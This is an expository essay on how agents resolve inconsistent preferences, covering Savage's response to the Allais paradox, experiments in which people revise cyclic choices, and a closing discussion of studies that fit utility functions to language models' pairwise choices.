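The statistician Leonard Savage described in unusual detail how he resolved an inconsistency in his own preferences. In May 1952 he was at a conference in Paris to present his theory that a rational person maximises expected utility. Over lunch, the economist Maurice Allais asked him to choose between two pairs of imaginary gambles. In the first pair, Gamble 1 gave $500,000 for certain, while Gamble 2 gave a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. In the second pair, Gamble 3 gave an 11 percent chance of $500,000 and Gamble 4 gave a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000, and both otherwise gave nothing. Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.

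These preferences do not form a cycle, but no expected-utility function fits both. We can set the utility of nothing to 0 and the utility of $2,500,000 to 1, and call the utility of $500,000 x. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 requires x > 0.10 + 0.89x, so x must be greater than 10/11. Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 requires 0.10 > 0.11x, so x must be less than 10/11.

Savage later thought of the four gambles as prizes in a lottery with 100 tickets:

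| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If the draw produces a ticket from 12 to 100, his choice of gamble makes no difference in either situation. If it produces one of the first eleven, he faces the same decision in both situations, which is whether to give up a certain $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000. He found that he would rather keep the $500,000, so he still preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 but now preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. He wrote in 1954 that in reversing his preference between Gambles 3 and 4 "I have corrected an error".

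Dietrich and colleagues use Broome's terms to reconstruct what happened. Savage's first preferences came to him automatically when he saw the gambles as lists of probabilities. When he looked at the tickets, he found that he preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 on the assumption that one of the first eleven tickets came up, and was indifferent on the assumption that any other ticket did. He reasoned from these attitudes to an overall preference for Gamble 3. This contradicted his old preference for Gamble 4, which he still had to give up.

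Savage does not describe how his preference between Allais's gambles changed, so Dietrich and colleagues draw on his remarks about cyclic preferences. When someone pointed out a cycle in his preferences, he felt as uncomfortable as when someone pointed out a contradiction in his beliefs. He found it "not at all difficult to reverse one of them", and when he considered the three preferences side by side, he discovered that at least one was no longer a preference. Dietrich and colleagues assume that the same thing happened with Allais's gambles. On their reading, Savage reasoned his way to the new preference, and the old one disappeared without further reasoning. They suggest that the old preference may instead have faded as soon as he stopped thinking about the gambles as lists of probabilities, before he had formed the new one.

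With Allais's help, Savage detected the conflict in his preferences and was able to change his preference. He did so because he had defended a theory as a standard for rational people and found himself violating it. He wasn't trying to avoid a loss, since the gambles were imaginary and nobody was running a money pump on him. Grace's conditions describe how the threat of loss could change an agent. Savage's case shows that commitment to a theory can also change an agent, though many agents have no such commitment.

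Savage also needed more than consistency to decide which preference to change, because he could have made his choices fit the theory by switching to Gamble 2 and keeping Gamble 4. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that he considered a third choice, between $500,000 and a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000, and used his preference there to settle the other two. Until he gave that preference priority, he had only added to his conflicting preferences. They don't object to the procedure, but they see no reason to think that it leads to the one correct answer.

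Allais would have denied that there was an error to correct. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, stresses that Allais was arguing about how a rational person chooses, not simply predicting what ordinary people do. On Allais's view, Savage's first answers could have been the rational ones, in which case Savage should have revised his theory rather than his answers.

Whether the change lasted is harder to judge. Savage reported that he still felt drawn to his original choices. Dietrich and colleagues think he kept the new preference because he approved of thinking about the gambles as lottery tickets. Someone without that attitude might go through the same steps and then return to the original choices when they see the probabilities again. If Savage's report that he changed his mind is accurate, he resolved the inconsistency himself, but we have no record of what he chose when he next saw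 the gambles in their original form.

Once Savage preferred Gambles 1 and 3, any x between 10/11 and 1 would fit his choices, whether or not his preferences had ever conflicted.

### Four ways to start choosing consistently

An agent that once chose in a cycle may start choosing consistently because it has reconsidered its preferences, as Savage did. This is internal repair if the new preference lasts. The agent has not repaired the inconsistency if it sees the problem, picks A over C once to please the experimenter, and goes back to C the next day.

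An agent may also adopt a rule that avoids the consequences of its inconsistent preferences without changing them. Infante and colleagues mention someone who never exchanges what she has for anything else. No dealer can run a money pump on her, but no fixed ranking of the options accounts for her choices, because they depend on what she already has. By contrast, an agent that dislikes being caught in a cycle could decide always to take the option that comes first in the alphabet. It would then choose A over B, B over C and A over C every time, and a utility function would fit its choices without error. But if it still valued C above A, the rule would only have stopped that preference from affecting its choices. The agent would have made a lasting change because of the conflict, but not an internal repair, because the conflict would remain.

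If someone else retrains the agent, the conflict may disappear completely without the agent having resolved it. Grace notes that conditions like hers could hold for an outside party with power over the agent, such as its creators, who might notice the cycle and remove it. But she doubts that consistency would add much to their motives, because they already want the agent's preferences to match their own. If their own preferences are consistent, training the agent to match them will make it more consistent whether or not anyone notices its cycle.

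A person who hires Broome's hypnotist is a less clear case. The hypnotist produces the new preference, and Broome would not call this reasoning. But the person brought about the change because of the conflict, so it counts as an internal repair if it lasts. The same would apply to an AI system that found a cycle in its preferences and arranged its own retraining to remove it, but not to a system whose developers retrained it on their own initiative.

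Finally, the agent's preferences may drift. Suppose the agent prefers C to A because C is a novelty. When the novelty wears off, the agent comes to prefer A to C and its cycle ends, but this would have happened even if it had never compared B with anything. Drift of this kind is not a repair, although it can look exactly like one from outside. It can even feel like one to the agent, since Savage too simply found that an old preference had gone. But his preference went because he had confronted the conflict and looked for another way to see the gambles.

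### If preferences are only patterns in choice

The agent with the alphabetical rule always chooses A over B, B over C and A over C, yet we said that it still had a conflict because it "valued" C above A. Many economists would object to dividing up the cases this way. They would say that an agent that never chooses C over A does not prefer C to A. If preferences are only patterns in choice, then a ranking that fits all the agent's choices is its preference ranking, and no hidden conflict can remain.

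Savage would have had some sympathy with this. In his formal theory, to prefer one option to another is, roughly, to choose it when only those two are available. He thought it very important to determine people's preferences from their choices rather than from their answers to introspective questions. By this definition, his own report does not establish that he came to prefer Gamble 3. To find out, we would have to offer him the gambles again and see which he chose.

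Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend a radical version of the view in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They argue that economists use preferences and utilities to organise and predict choices, and take no position on what goes on in people's minds or brains. A utility function that fits the choices therefore does all that economists need it to do, and anyone who complains that it fails to match something inside the person has misunderstood its purpose.

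The philosopher Daniel Dennett reached a similar position from the study of minds. On his view, interpretationism, an agent has a desire if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent with that desire. Dennett thought such desires were real, because the patterns that let us predict an agent's behaviour exist, and we would miss them if we described only its physical parts. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider interpretationism as one of two leading approaches to whether language models have beliefs and desires. The other, representationalism, also looks at a system's internal states. Goldstein and Levinstein think that whether the models have desires depends mainly on whether their outputs are stable enough to be best explained as the pursuit of goals. They find the models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

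Even under interpretationism, a fitted ranking is not always the agent's preference ranking. We can predict the agent with the 60, 90 and 65 percent shares more accurately by describing it as choosing in a cycle than by using any ranking. An interpretationist may accept some loss of accuracy to make an agent look more rational, but would have to explain why the less accurate description is the right one here. The interpretationist objection is strongest when a ranking fits almost perfectly, as it does for the agent with the alphabetical rule.

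One reply from philosophers who think that preferences are mental states is that someone can choose consistently without having evaluated the options. Hausman defines a preference as the result of an evaluation: a person prefers x to y if she ranks x above y after thinking about everything she takes to bear on their value. Suppose a manager receives the files of two job applicants, stacked in alphabetical order, and always takes the one on top without reading either. An observer would conclude that the manager prefers applicant A to applicant B. If we reverse the stack, the manager will choose B, so the observer can discover the mistake by watching more choices. A defender of the pattern view can therefore accept the example and say that the observer had not seen enough of the manager's choices.

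Infante and colleagues give an example that is harder to accommodate. Many people make Savage's original choices, and an analyst can fit those choices better by giving each stated probability more or less weight than its true size. The move from 99 percent to certainty then counts for more than the move from 10 to 11 percent. Relative to expected utility theory, people who choose this way act as if they had false beliefs about the probabilities. But the experimenter has just told them the probabilities, and if asked how likely a 1 percent outcome is, they would presumably say 1 percent. The model predicts their choices well, but they don't hold the false beliefs that the "as if" description attributes to them. Infante and colleagues think that expected utility theory, too, is a first approximation to what people choose, not to how they reason.

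Franz Dietrich and Christian List defend treating preferences as mental states on scientific grounds. They compare the pattern view with behaviourism in psychology, which treated people as systems that turn stimuli into responses. Noam Chomsky argued that behaviourists would struggle to explain how children learn to speak. Children make some grammatical mistakes but almost never make others that are equally possible, so they do not seem to learn by random trial and error. Linguists had to suppose that something in the child's mind produced this pattern. Dietrich and List think economists should likewise treat preferences as states we cannot see but have good reason to believe in, because they explain what we can see. They agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economists should not try to reduce decision theory to brain science. Schipper adds that even standard economics has content that no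 general procedure for observing choices could reveal.

These replies make it reasonable to think that preferences are more than patterns, but a committed defender of the pattern view could still hold it. The claim that an agent has repaired its own preferences does not depend on who is right. Suppose that Gul, Pesendorfer and Dennett are correct, and that an agent whose choices perfectly fit the ranking A, B, C therefore has that ranking. An analyst who says that the agent became consistent by resolving a conflict is also claiming that its choices used to form a different pattern, that they changed, and that the conflict caused the change. A utility function fitted to choices made at one time supports none of these further claims.

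Gul and Pesendorfer would probably agree that a utility function can fit an agent's choices well without showing how the agent works internally. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2006), they suppose that drug addicts' purchases turn out to be consistent and ask whether this would show that addicts have no separate brain functions. They clearly expect the answer to be no. They were criticising economists who mix brain science with the theory of choice, but by the same reasoning, a good fit would not show that an addict had overcome an inner conflict.

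Fitting one utility function to all of an agent's choices can also hide the fact that the agent resolved an inconsistency. Suppose an agent always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A for the first 50 trials of each pair. It then notices the cycle and switches to choosing A over C for the next 50 trials of each pair, leaving its other choices unchanged. An analyst who pools all the trials will see that the agent always chose A over B and B over C, but split its choices evenly between A and C. The ranking A, B, C matches 250 of the 300 choices, or 83 percent. An agent that instead tossed a coin between A and C throughout would be expected to produce the same totals. The analyst could tell the two agents apart only by looking at the order of their choices.

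On the pattern view, a repair would itself be a pattern over time. The agent chooses in a cycle, encounters the conflict, changes one of its choices and keeps to the change. If the conflict caused the change, similar agents that never encountered it should mostly go on choosing in a cycle. An observer would need records of the agent's choices before and after the change, and a comparison group. Psychologists have collected some of this evidence by showing people their own inconsistent choices and letting them choose again.

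## What people do when shown their own inconsistent choices

In the 1960s, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business executives a set of choices, had them read arguments for and against the rules of decision theory, and then discussed the rules with them for about half an hour. Most of their choices agreed with the rules, either from the start or after the discussion. Amos Tversky reported in 1969 that students often chose in cycles but endorsed transitivity when he pointed the cycles out. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reviews these experiments and repeats a concern that in a free discussion like MacCrimmon's, an experimenter may push people towards the rules without meaning to. In more recent experiments, people see their conflicting choices on a screen and can resolve the conflicts in any direction or leave them unresolved.

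### Choosing a rule, breaking it and facing the conflict

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, ran an experiment of this kind with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

First, the participants said which of six standard rules, including transitivity, they wanted their choices to follow. Coloured circles stood for lotteries with prizes of up to $30, but nobody knew which was which. The picture for transitivity showed that if someone chose one circle over a second, and the second over a third, following the rule meant choosing the first over the third. Participants could have the rule applied to that last choice or make it themselves. This decision could determine their pay, so they had a reason to accept a rule only if they expected to like its results.

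Participants also saw the reverse of each rule. Under reverse transitivity, someone who chooses A over B and B over C gets C rather than A, which completes a cycle. About 83 percent of participants accepted transitivity and 11 percent accepted its reverse, so they were not simply agreeing to whatever the experimenters offered.

Next, the participants made 33 choices between lotteries, most of them taken from earlier experiments in which people had broken the rules. People who had accepted a rule did not break it less often than people who had not. They broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of those who had accepted transitivity, 43 percent broke it at least once.

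Finally, each participant saw every conflict between a rule they had accepted and the lotteries they had chosen. The screen showed the two side by side, with a neutrally worded note that the rule implied a different choice. Participants could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing, and their revised answers could also determine their pay.

| Response to the conflict | All six rules (468 conflicts) | Transitivity (41) | Reverse transitivity (22) |
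|---|---|---|---|
| Changed lottery choices to fit the rule | 47% | 66% | 0% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 5% | 50% |
| Left the conflict standing | 37% | 17% | 23% |
| Did both, or changed choices but still broke the rule | 3% | 12% | 27% |

People whose choices conflicted with transitivity were about thirteen times as likely to change the choices as to drop the rule, while nobody changed their choices to fit reverse transitivity. This is direct evidence that seeing a conflict can lead people to change their choices. No utility function fitted to their first choices could provide this evidence.

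Nielsen and Rehbeck call a violation a mistake if the person would not keep it after understanding what the rule and the choices imply. They take no position on what causes such mistakes. An internal repair must last, but the study did not test whether the changes lasted, because each participant revised a given conflict only once, within the same hour.

Some participants probably left conflicts unresolved because they were tired of the task, so they may not have been defending their inconsistent choices. Participants left 31 percent of conflicts unresolved the first time they faced one for a given rule and 40 percent the last time, though this rise could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, which produced more conflicts per person, the figure rose from 33 to 65 percent.

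### Which rules people correct their choices to fit

The total for all six rules doesn't show how widely the results differed between rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online experiment with 500 people on the independence axiom. Someone who follows this axiom and chooses lottery p over lottery q will also choose p mixed with a third lottery over q mixed with that lottery in the same proportion. Participants changed their lottery choices in 31 percent of conflicts with the axiom and in 31 percent of conflicts with its reverse, so these changes are weak evidence of the axiom's appeal. Many participants may have gone along with whichever rule was on the screen. Those who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning were about twice as likely to change their lottery choices as to drop the axiom, while those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either.

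Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data. The original analysis had treated every conflict as a separate piece of evidence, although one person could contribute many. They instead calculated the share of violations each person had corrected, and compared each rule with its reverse. They found a clear difference for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The latter requires that someone who picks p from p, q and r also picks p when only p and q are available.

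Bayle and colleagues then tested the second of these rules on 451 new participants online. In the original data, people had corrected 71 percent of their violations of the rule and 17 percent of their violations of its reverse. In the new sample, they corrected 21 and 7 percent. People again corrected violations of the rule more often than violations of its reverse, but they now left most violations of the rule uncorrected. Bayle and colleagues did not repeat the test for transitivity, because too few people accept its reverse for a good comparison. The striking result for transitivity in this design is therefore still based on 41 conflicts.

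Some of those 41 may never have been real conflicts. Bayle and colleagues point out that in two of the three sets of lotteries used to test transitivity, few people chose in a cycle, probably because one lottery was clearly better than the others. Anyone who did choose in a cycle there may not have been paying attention. They would readily correct the choice, which would remove the cycle from the record, but their preferences would have been transitive all along.

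### Cycles that people keep

Other cycles have a reason behind them. Suppose that one random draw settles all three of these lotteries, so that people who choose one of them can see what they would have won with another:

| Lottery | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| M | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| S | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who wants to avoid regret may choose lottery M over lottery R, for fear of getting €5 when M would have paid €14. The same person may choose S over M, for fear of getting €3 when S would have paid €9, and R over S, for fear of getting €9 when R would have paid €24. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden offered 100 people a version of these lotteries in 1991, and 21 percent of them chose in this cycle. Someone who chose this way to avoid regret could look at the three choices together and see nothing to correct.

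Herweg, Hippel and colleagues ran a modified version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment with 237 people in Bonn, using lotteries like these (*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, 2026). They left out the reverse rules, which they suspected had made the standard rules look attractive by contrast. They also let people revise all their choices related to a rule together, whether or not those choices broke it.

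The study counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and choosing in line with it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70 percent of the violations in these two groups were intentional. For transitivity alone, the figure was 73 percent.

Herweg and colleagues counted different people from Nielsen and Rehbeck, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to participants who had accepted a rule at the outset, which excluded anyone who had never wanted to follow it. When Herweg and colleagues looked only at people who had first endorsed transitivity, the share of violations that were intentional fell from 73 to 43 percent.

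Even 43 percent is far above the figure for Nielsen and Rehbeck's study, where about 7 percent of clear-cut violations of transitivity would be intentional by the same standard. How the lotteries were displayed does not seem to explain the gap. Herweg and colleagues showed their lotteries to another 112 people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer format, which does not reveal what another lottery would have paid, and the intentional share for transitivity (counting everyone) was 83 percent. The lotteries themselves may matter more. If Nielsen and Rehbeck's cycles came mostly from slips, and those in Bonn mostly from reasons such as regret, we would expect people to correct the slips and keep many of the cycles they had reasons for.

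Paul Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that some people still violate Savage's sure-thing principle after seeing arguments for and against it. This is the rule Savage followed when he ignored the lottery tickets that paid the same whichever gamble he chose. Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people imaginary gambles like the ones Allais put to Savage, then showed them the arguments. Few people changed their answers. In a second experiment, participants read the arguments before they chose. They rated the argument against the principle as more convincing, yet in Allais's problem most of them chose as the principle requires.

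The first of these experiments was small and involved no real money. Humphrey and Kruse (2024) repeated it in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?* with 147 people who chose between gambles for real payments, and the violations again persisted despite the arguments. Both results are consistent with Bayle and his co-authors' finding that people do not reliably correct violations of independence. Because both experiments tested a form of the independence axiom, not transitivity, they do not show how people respond to cycles.

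### Reconsidering a retirement plan, twice

Benjamin and colleagues studied cycles more closely and over a longer period. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices among five retirement investment plans, some riskier than others, that would each provide a yearly income from age 65. The students chose between every pair of plans in three formats. For example, one format showed a plan as a two-stage lottery, and another showed only the final chances of each income. The students also made some of the same decisions one step at a time.

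Students whose choices in one format contained a cycle read on a later screen that the researchers could not work out how to rank the plans. They could agree to rank the plans themselves or tick a box to decline. The screen included no rule or argument. Students agreed about 73 percent of the time.

The researchers invited 275 of the students back two to four weeks later, and 237 came. Most of them faced different sums of money the second time. Each student could have a cycle in up to three formats, and the averages were:

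| Stage | Average number of formats with a cycle |
|---|---|
| First session, first choices | 1.1 |
| First session, after reconsidering | 0.1 |
| Second session, first choices | 0.8 |
| Second session, after reconsidering | 0.2 |

Between the first choices and the last, the share of formats with a cycle fell from 38.1 to 5.3 percent. But most of the cycles that disappeared in the first session had returned by the start of the second. Students who saw new sums of money may have kept their earlier changes and formed new cycles among the slightly different plans. Even so, the return of cycles suggests that these students had not learned a general way of evaluating plans that would prevent cycles.

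Students who happened to see the same sums in both sessions provide a better test of whether the changes lasted. If they had settled on a ranking in the first session, they should have ended the second with the same one. Their first choices in the two sessions agreed 72.5 percent of the time, and their final choices agreed 77.7 percent of the time. Reconsidering made their preferences somewhat more stable, but more than a fifth of their final choices still changed within a month.

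The students also became more consistent across formats. At first, they made different choices in 22.4 percent of the cases where only the presentation had changed, but by the end this had fallen to 8.4 percent. When the screen showed them such a conflict, they revised their choices to agree 46 percent of the time. To check that people were not changing answers just because someone had asked, the researchers also invited them to reconsider choices that already agreed, and they changed only 1.9 percent of those. One kind of inconsistency did not decline. Some students' later investment choices depended on whether they had earlier turned down a safe plan (13.9 percent at the beginning and 14.2 percent at the end).

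When students changed a choice to remove a conflict between formats, the researchers asked them why. About 46 percent said they had made a mistake the first time, and another 38 percent said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. If these reports are accurate, many revisions corrected mistakes without any change in preference and many others reflected new preferences, but both kinds would look the same in the choice data.

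When students refused to rank a cycle of plans, they said in 46 percent of cases that they did not know which plan they preferred, and in only 15 percent that the plans were equally good. Some of these cycles may have come from gaps in the students' preferences, and removing them would then mean forming a preference for the first time. Before the experiment, the researchers had also described a game-show winner who prefers prize A to prize B, B to C, and C to A. More than half of the students said they could imagine feeling that way, but those who could were hardly more likely to choose in cycles themselves.

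### Whether a fit to the first choices predicts the revised ones

If a utility function fitted to someone's inconsistent choices describes how that person will resolve them, it should predict which choices the person changes. Benjamin and colleagues have some evidence on this for their students as a group. They fitted a standard formula in which one number, relative risk aversion, represents how strongly a person avoids risk. In the formula, every departure from consistent choice is a random error. They let both average risk aversion and the size of the errors change from stage to stage.

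When the students revised their choices, they moved on average towards the riskier plans, even though their estimated average risk aversion did not change detectably. The researchers attribute this shift to a fall of about 70 percent in the variance of the errors. Estimated risk aversion was low enough from the start that most students would have chosen the riskier plan in every comparison if they had made no errors. Errors pushed some of their first choices towards the safer plans, so as the errors shrank, the choices moved closer to those the formula implied.

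On this account, the fit to the first choices pointed in the direction the group moved. But the evidence is limited, because the estimates are imprecise and an average can stay still while individuals move in opposite directions. The formula would also count a cycle as error even if the student really had cyclic preferences and then gave them up. The researchers warn that their conclusion depends on the formula being right.

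The researchers also found that students' first choices did not predict their reconsidered choices within any of the formats. They were surprised that students did not tend to revise towards the choices they had made in the simpler formats.

None of these experiments fitted a ranking to each person's first choices and then checked whether people broke their cycles in the direction of that ranking. The comparison would be simple to make. Take the agent with the 60, 90 and 65 percent shares. If it resolves its cycle as the Bradley–Terry ranking implies, it will start preferring B to A and A to C. If it follows the Kemeny ranking, it will reverse only its weak preference for A over B. An experimenter could record the choices, fit both rankings, show the agent its cycle and see which ranking, if either, it moved towards. (The same test could be run on a language model.)

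The Cornell data come close to allowing such a test, but each student chose between two given plans only once in each format. If three plans form a cycle in one format, each plan beats one of the others and loses to one, so those choices do not single out a ranking of the three. Pooling the formats would give only three choices for each pair. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's online participants wrote that the lotteries that conflicted with the rule "were the ones that troubled me most to choose", and had switched them all. This is only one person's remark, and it concerns the independence axiom. But if people generally reverse the preferences they are least sure of, a larger experiment should find that, for an agent like this one, the Kemeny ranking predicts revisions better than the Bradley–Terry ranking does.

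### Ratings that spread apart after a choice

Psychologists have faced a closely related problem, in which people's preferences seem to change but may not have. In 1956, Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, let them choose one of two to keep, and then asked them to rate the appliances again. This procedure became known as the free-choice paradigm. The chosen appliance tended to go up in the ratings and the rejected one to go down, a pattern called the spreading of alternatives. For decades, most psychologists took this to show that people adjust their preferences to justify their choices.

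Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the ratings of chosen and rejected items can spread apart even if nobody's preferences change. Ratings measure people's preferences imperfectly, and a later choice provides more information about the same preferences. When researchers sort items into chosen and rejected, they use that extra information to decide which ratings to compare.

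Suppose a woman's liking for any poster is either 4 or 6, with equal chances, and never changes. When she rates a poster, her rating is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. She gives posters X and Y a 5 each. For each poster, it is equally likely that she likes it at 4 and rated it too high, or likes it at 6 and rated it too low. There are therefore four equally likely cases. She then takes the poster she likes more, or either one if she likes them equally. When she rates the posters again, her average rating will equal her actual liking:

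| Liking for X and Y | Average new rating of chosen poster | Average new rating of rejected poster |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 and 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 and 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 and 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Average of the four cases | 5.5 | 4.5 |

She likes both posters exactly as much as she did before she chose. Her ratings were both 5 at first and are now a full point apart, so the choice appears to have made her like one poster more and the other less.

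To correct for this, Chen and Risen propose comparing the usual group with people who rate the items twice before they choose. In the example, the second group would show the same one-point spread, although they chose too late to affect either rating. Only a larger spread in the usual group would be evidence that choosing had changed anyone's preferences. Chen and Risen did find spreading among people who chose after both ratings.

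A real effect remains after researchers correct for this artefact. *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined about forty studies with corrected designs. On average, making a choice widened the gap between people's ratings of the chosen and rejected options by about 0.4 standard deviations more than the artefact could explain, which psychologists would usually call a small to moderate effect. So people's preferences do sometimes shift to fit their choices, but we can't measure how much from a before-and-after comparison alone.

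A fall in the number of cycles can be similarly misleading, because it can happen without any change in preferences. Suppose someone always prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, but picks the wrong option in 20 percent of comparisons. Their three choices will form a cycle 16 percent of the time. If they are more careful the second time and pick the wrong option in only 5 percent of comparisons, cycles will appear just under 5 percent of the time, a fall of more than two-thirds.

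People tend to become more consistent when they choose again. In an experiment by Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman, described by Benjamin and colleagues, people made 25 risky choices twice and could then revise some of them, without any mention of a rule or inconsistency. A version of Afriat's index, on which 1 means perfectly consistent with expected utility theory, rose from 0.676 to 0.761. The Cornell experiment can't measure how much showing people their cycles adds to this effect, because it had no comparison group of people who chose in cycles and then chose again without seeing the conflict. Its checks on choices that were already consistent show that students rarely changed answers at random, but not what the students with cycles would have done without being shown them.

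### Evaluations that change during a decision

Dan Simon, Daniel Krawczyk and Keith Holyoak tried to observe preferences changing as people made a decision. In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* (2004), they first asked people how desirable they found various features of a job, such as salary, commute and holidays, and how important each feature was. Later, they offered the same people a choice between two jobs. Each job was better in some respects, so the earlier ratings gave people reasons to take either one.

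As people moved towards a decision, they came to rate the features of the job they favoured as more desirable and those of the other job as less desirable. They also changed their views about which features mattered. By the end, their evaluations supported the decision much more uniformly than before. Simon and his colleagues call these changes coherence shifts, and found them even before people had committed to a job.

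The free-choice artefact could in principle produce some of this pattern, since people's decisions reveal which features they liked all along. But the researchers also influenced the decision by giving one job a more attractive location, and people then viewed that job's unrelated features more favourably. An error in the first ratings cannot easily explain this, because the location the researchers gave a job is no evidence of how much someone originally minded a long commute.

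A coherence shift changes a person's own evaluations and reduces the conflict among them. The direction of the change can depend on the decision at hand. If the other job had come with the better location, the same person might have resolved the same mixed feelings the opposite way, and ratings taken beforehand would not have shown which way. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (2008), Simon, Krawczyk and two colleagues went back to people some time after they had chosen a job and found that their ratings had moved back towards where they started.

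## Utility functions fitted to language models

Researchers can present thousands of choices to a language model separately, so that no answer influences the next. Mazeika and colleagues did this with 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. They fitted a utility function to each model's answers, found that these functions predicted the choices of the more capable models well, and concluded that these models had developed value systems of their own. Other researchers have since adopted the method, and some treat the quality of the fit as a measure of how coherent a model's preferences are.

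### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

The study used short descriptions of 500 outcomes. Some were gifts to the model, such as a kayak or $500,000. Others were chores, such as spending three hours on an infographic about the history of mathematics, or world events, such as a 10 percent fall in global poverty or a devastating asteroid impact. Each question presented two outcomes as observations about the state of the world and asked which implied state the model would prefer. The model had to reply with only "A" or "B". It answered each question ten times with the outcomes in each order, and the researchers pooled the 20 answers to get the share that favored each outcome, such as 80 percent for the kayak.

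Asking about all 124,750 possible pairs of the 500 outcomes would have been expensive, so the researchers asked about 8,965, roughly 7 percent. They began with random pairs, comparing each outcome with two others, and fitted a first set of utilities. They then added pairs in batches of up to 500, refitting the utilities after each batch. They favoured pairs whose fitted utilities were close together and whose outcomes had so far appeared in few comparisons, because those answers would be most informative about the ranking. The final Thurstonian model had 1,000 parameters, a mean and a spread for each outcome.

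The researchers tested the fitted utilities on other pairs, picked at random and kept out of the fitting. A prediction was correct if the outcome with the higher utility was the one the language model had chosen more often. Random pairs are often easier to predict than the close calls the researchers preferred for the fitting. For example, even a rough ranking should predict that a model will choose a kayak over an asteroid impact.

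### How well the utilities predicted choices

For comparison, the researchers fitted utilities to a program that answered "A" or "B" at random. The other column gives the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Measure | Random answers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average share for the more popular option in a pair | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Correct predictions on held-out pairs | 50.3% | 92.0% |
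| Trios that form a cycle | about 33% | about 2.5% |

(The random program scores above 50 percent in the first row because 20 coin tosses rarely split exactly ten to ten. The paper gives the cycle rates as logarithms, −0.484 and −1.61, which the table converts from base 10.)

The ranking fitted to the random answers predicted new random answers no better than chance. GPT-4o's answers therefore contain a real pattern, and a single ranking captures most of it. Even so, 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million trios, so a cycle rate of 2.5 percent across the whole list would mean about half a million cycles. The accuracy figure doesn't show whether these cycles are momentary errors or stable conflicts.

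More capable models had more predictable preferences. The accuracy of the fitted utility functions had a correlation of 75.6 percent with the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Preference cycles became rarer as MMLU scores rose, and Mazeika and colleagues report that they fell below 1 percent in the largest models. The more capable models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires.

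The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated across many superficial changes to the questions. The researchers tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini with questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options and in the middle of long software records. The pattern therefore probably did not depend on one particular layout of the question.

### From a good fit to utility maximisation

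The claims in the paper's first figure go well beyond these measurements. The figure contrasts an older view of AI systems with the new finding that "AI outputs are shaped by utility maximization" and that AIs are acquiring their own goals and values.

To support the claim about maximisation, the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire. They computed the model's utilities for the possible answers and checked how often its free answer had the highest utility. The largest models gave the highest-utility answer more than 60 percent of the time, and less capable models did so less often.

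This is better evidence than A-or-B answers alone, because the model had to come up with an answer without seeing two options. It shows that two ways of asking about preferences often give the same result. "Shaped by" is a stronger claim, because it implies that the model's utilities cause its answers. But a model might answer both kinds of question with the museum's most famous painting simply because that painting appears most often in its training data. Its answers would then match even though it never compared the paintings' utilities and picked the highest. Simple probes trained to predict the utilities from the models' internal activity provide a different kind of evidence.

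Online critics objected that consistent answers to simple questions are required for maximising utility but don't amount to it. Mantas Mazeika, the paper's first author, replied that what language models say is effectively what they do. One critic answered that no painting was actually at risk and that a model can presumably tell a questionnaire from an emergency. People, too, talk differently about an imaginary fire and a real one. A match between two hypothetical answers cannot settle whether models act as they say.

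An appendix to the paper more modestly describes utilities as a coordinate system for whatever values an agent holds. For models that do not act as agents, utilities let researchers test whether any coherent utility function could account for the outputs. This is close to the representational view that Okasha described, and the 92 percent figure supports it directly. The view does not require the model to consult a utility function or to have removed any conflict from its preferences.

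### Different models, not one model changing

The finding that coherence grows with scale comes from comparing separate models, such as those in the Qwen2.5 family, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training). The largest model did not start with the smallest one's preference cycles and work through them, so we cannot conclude from the comparison that any model once had such cycles and then resolved them.

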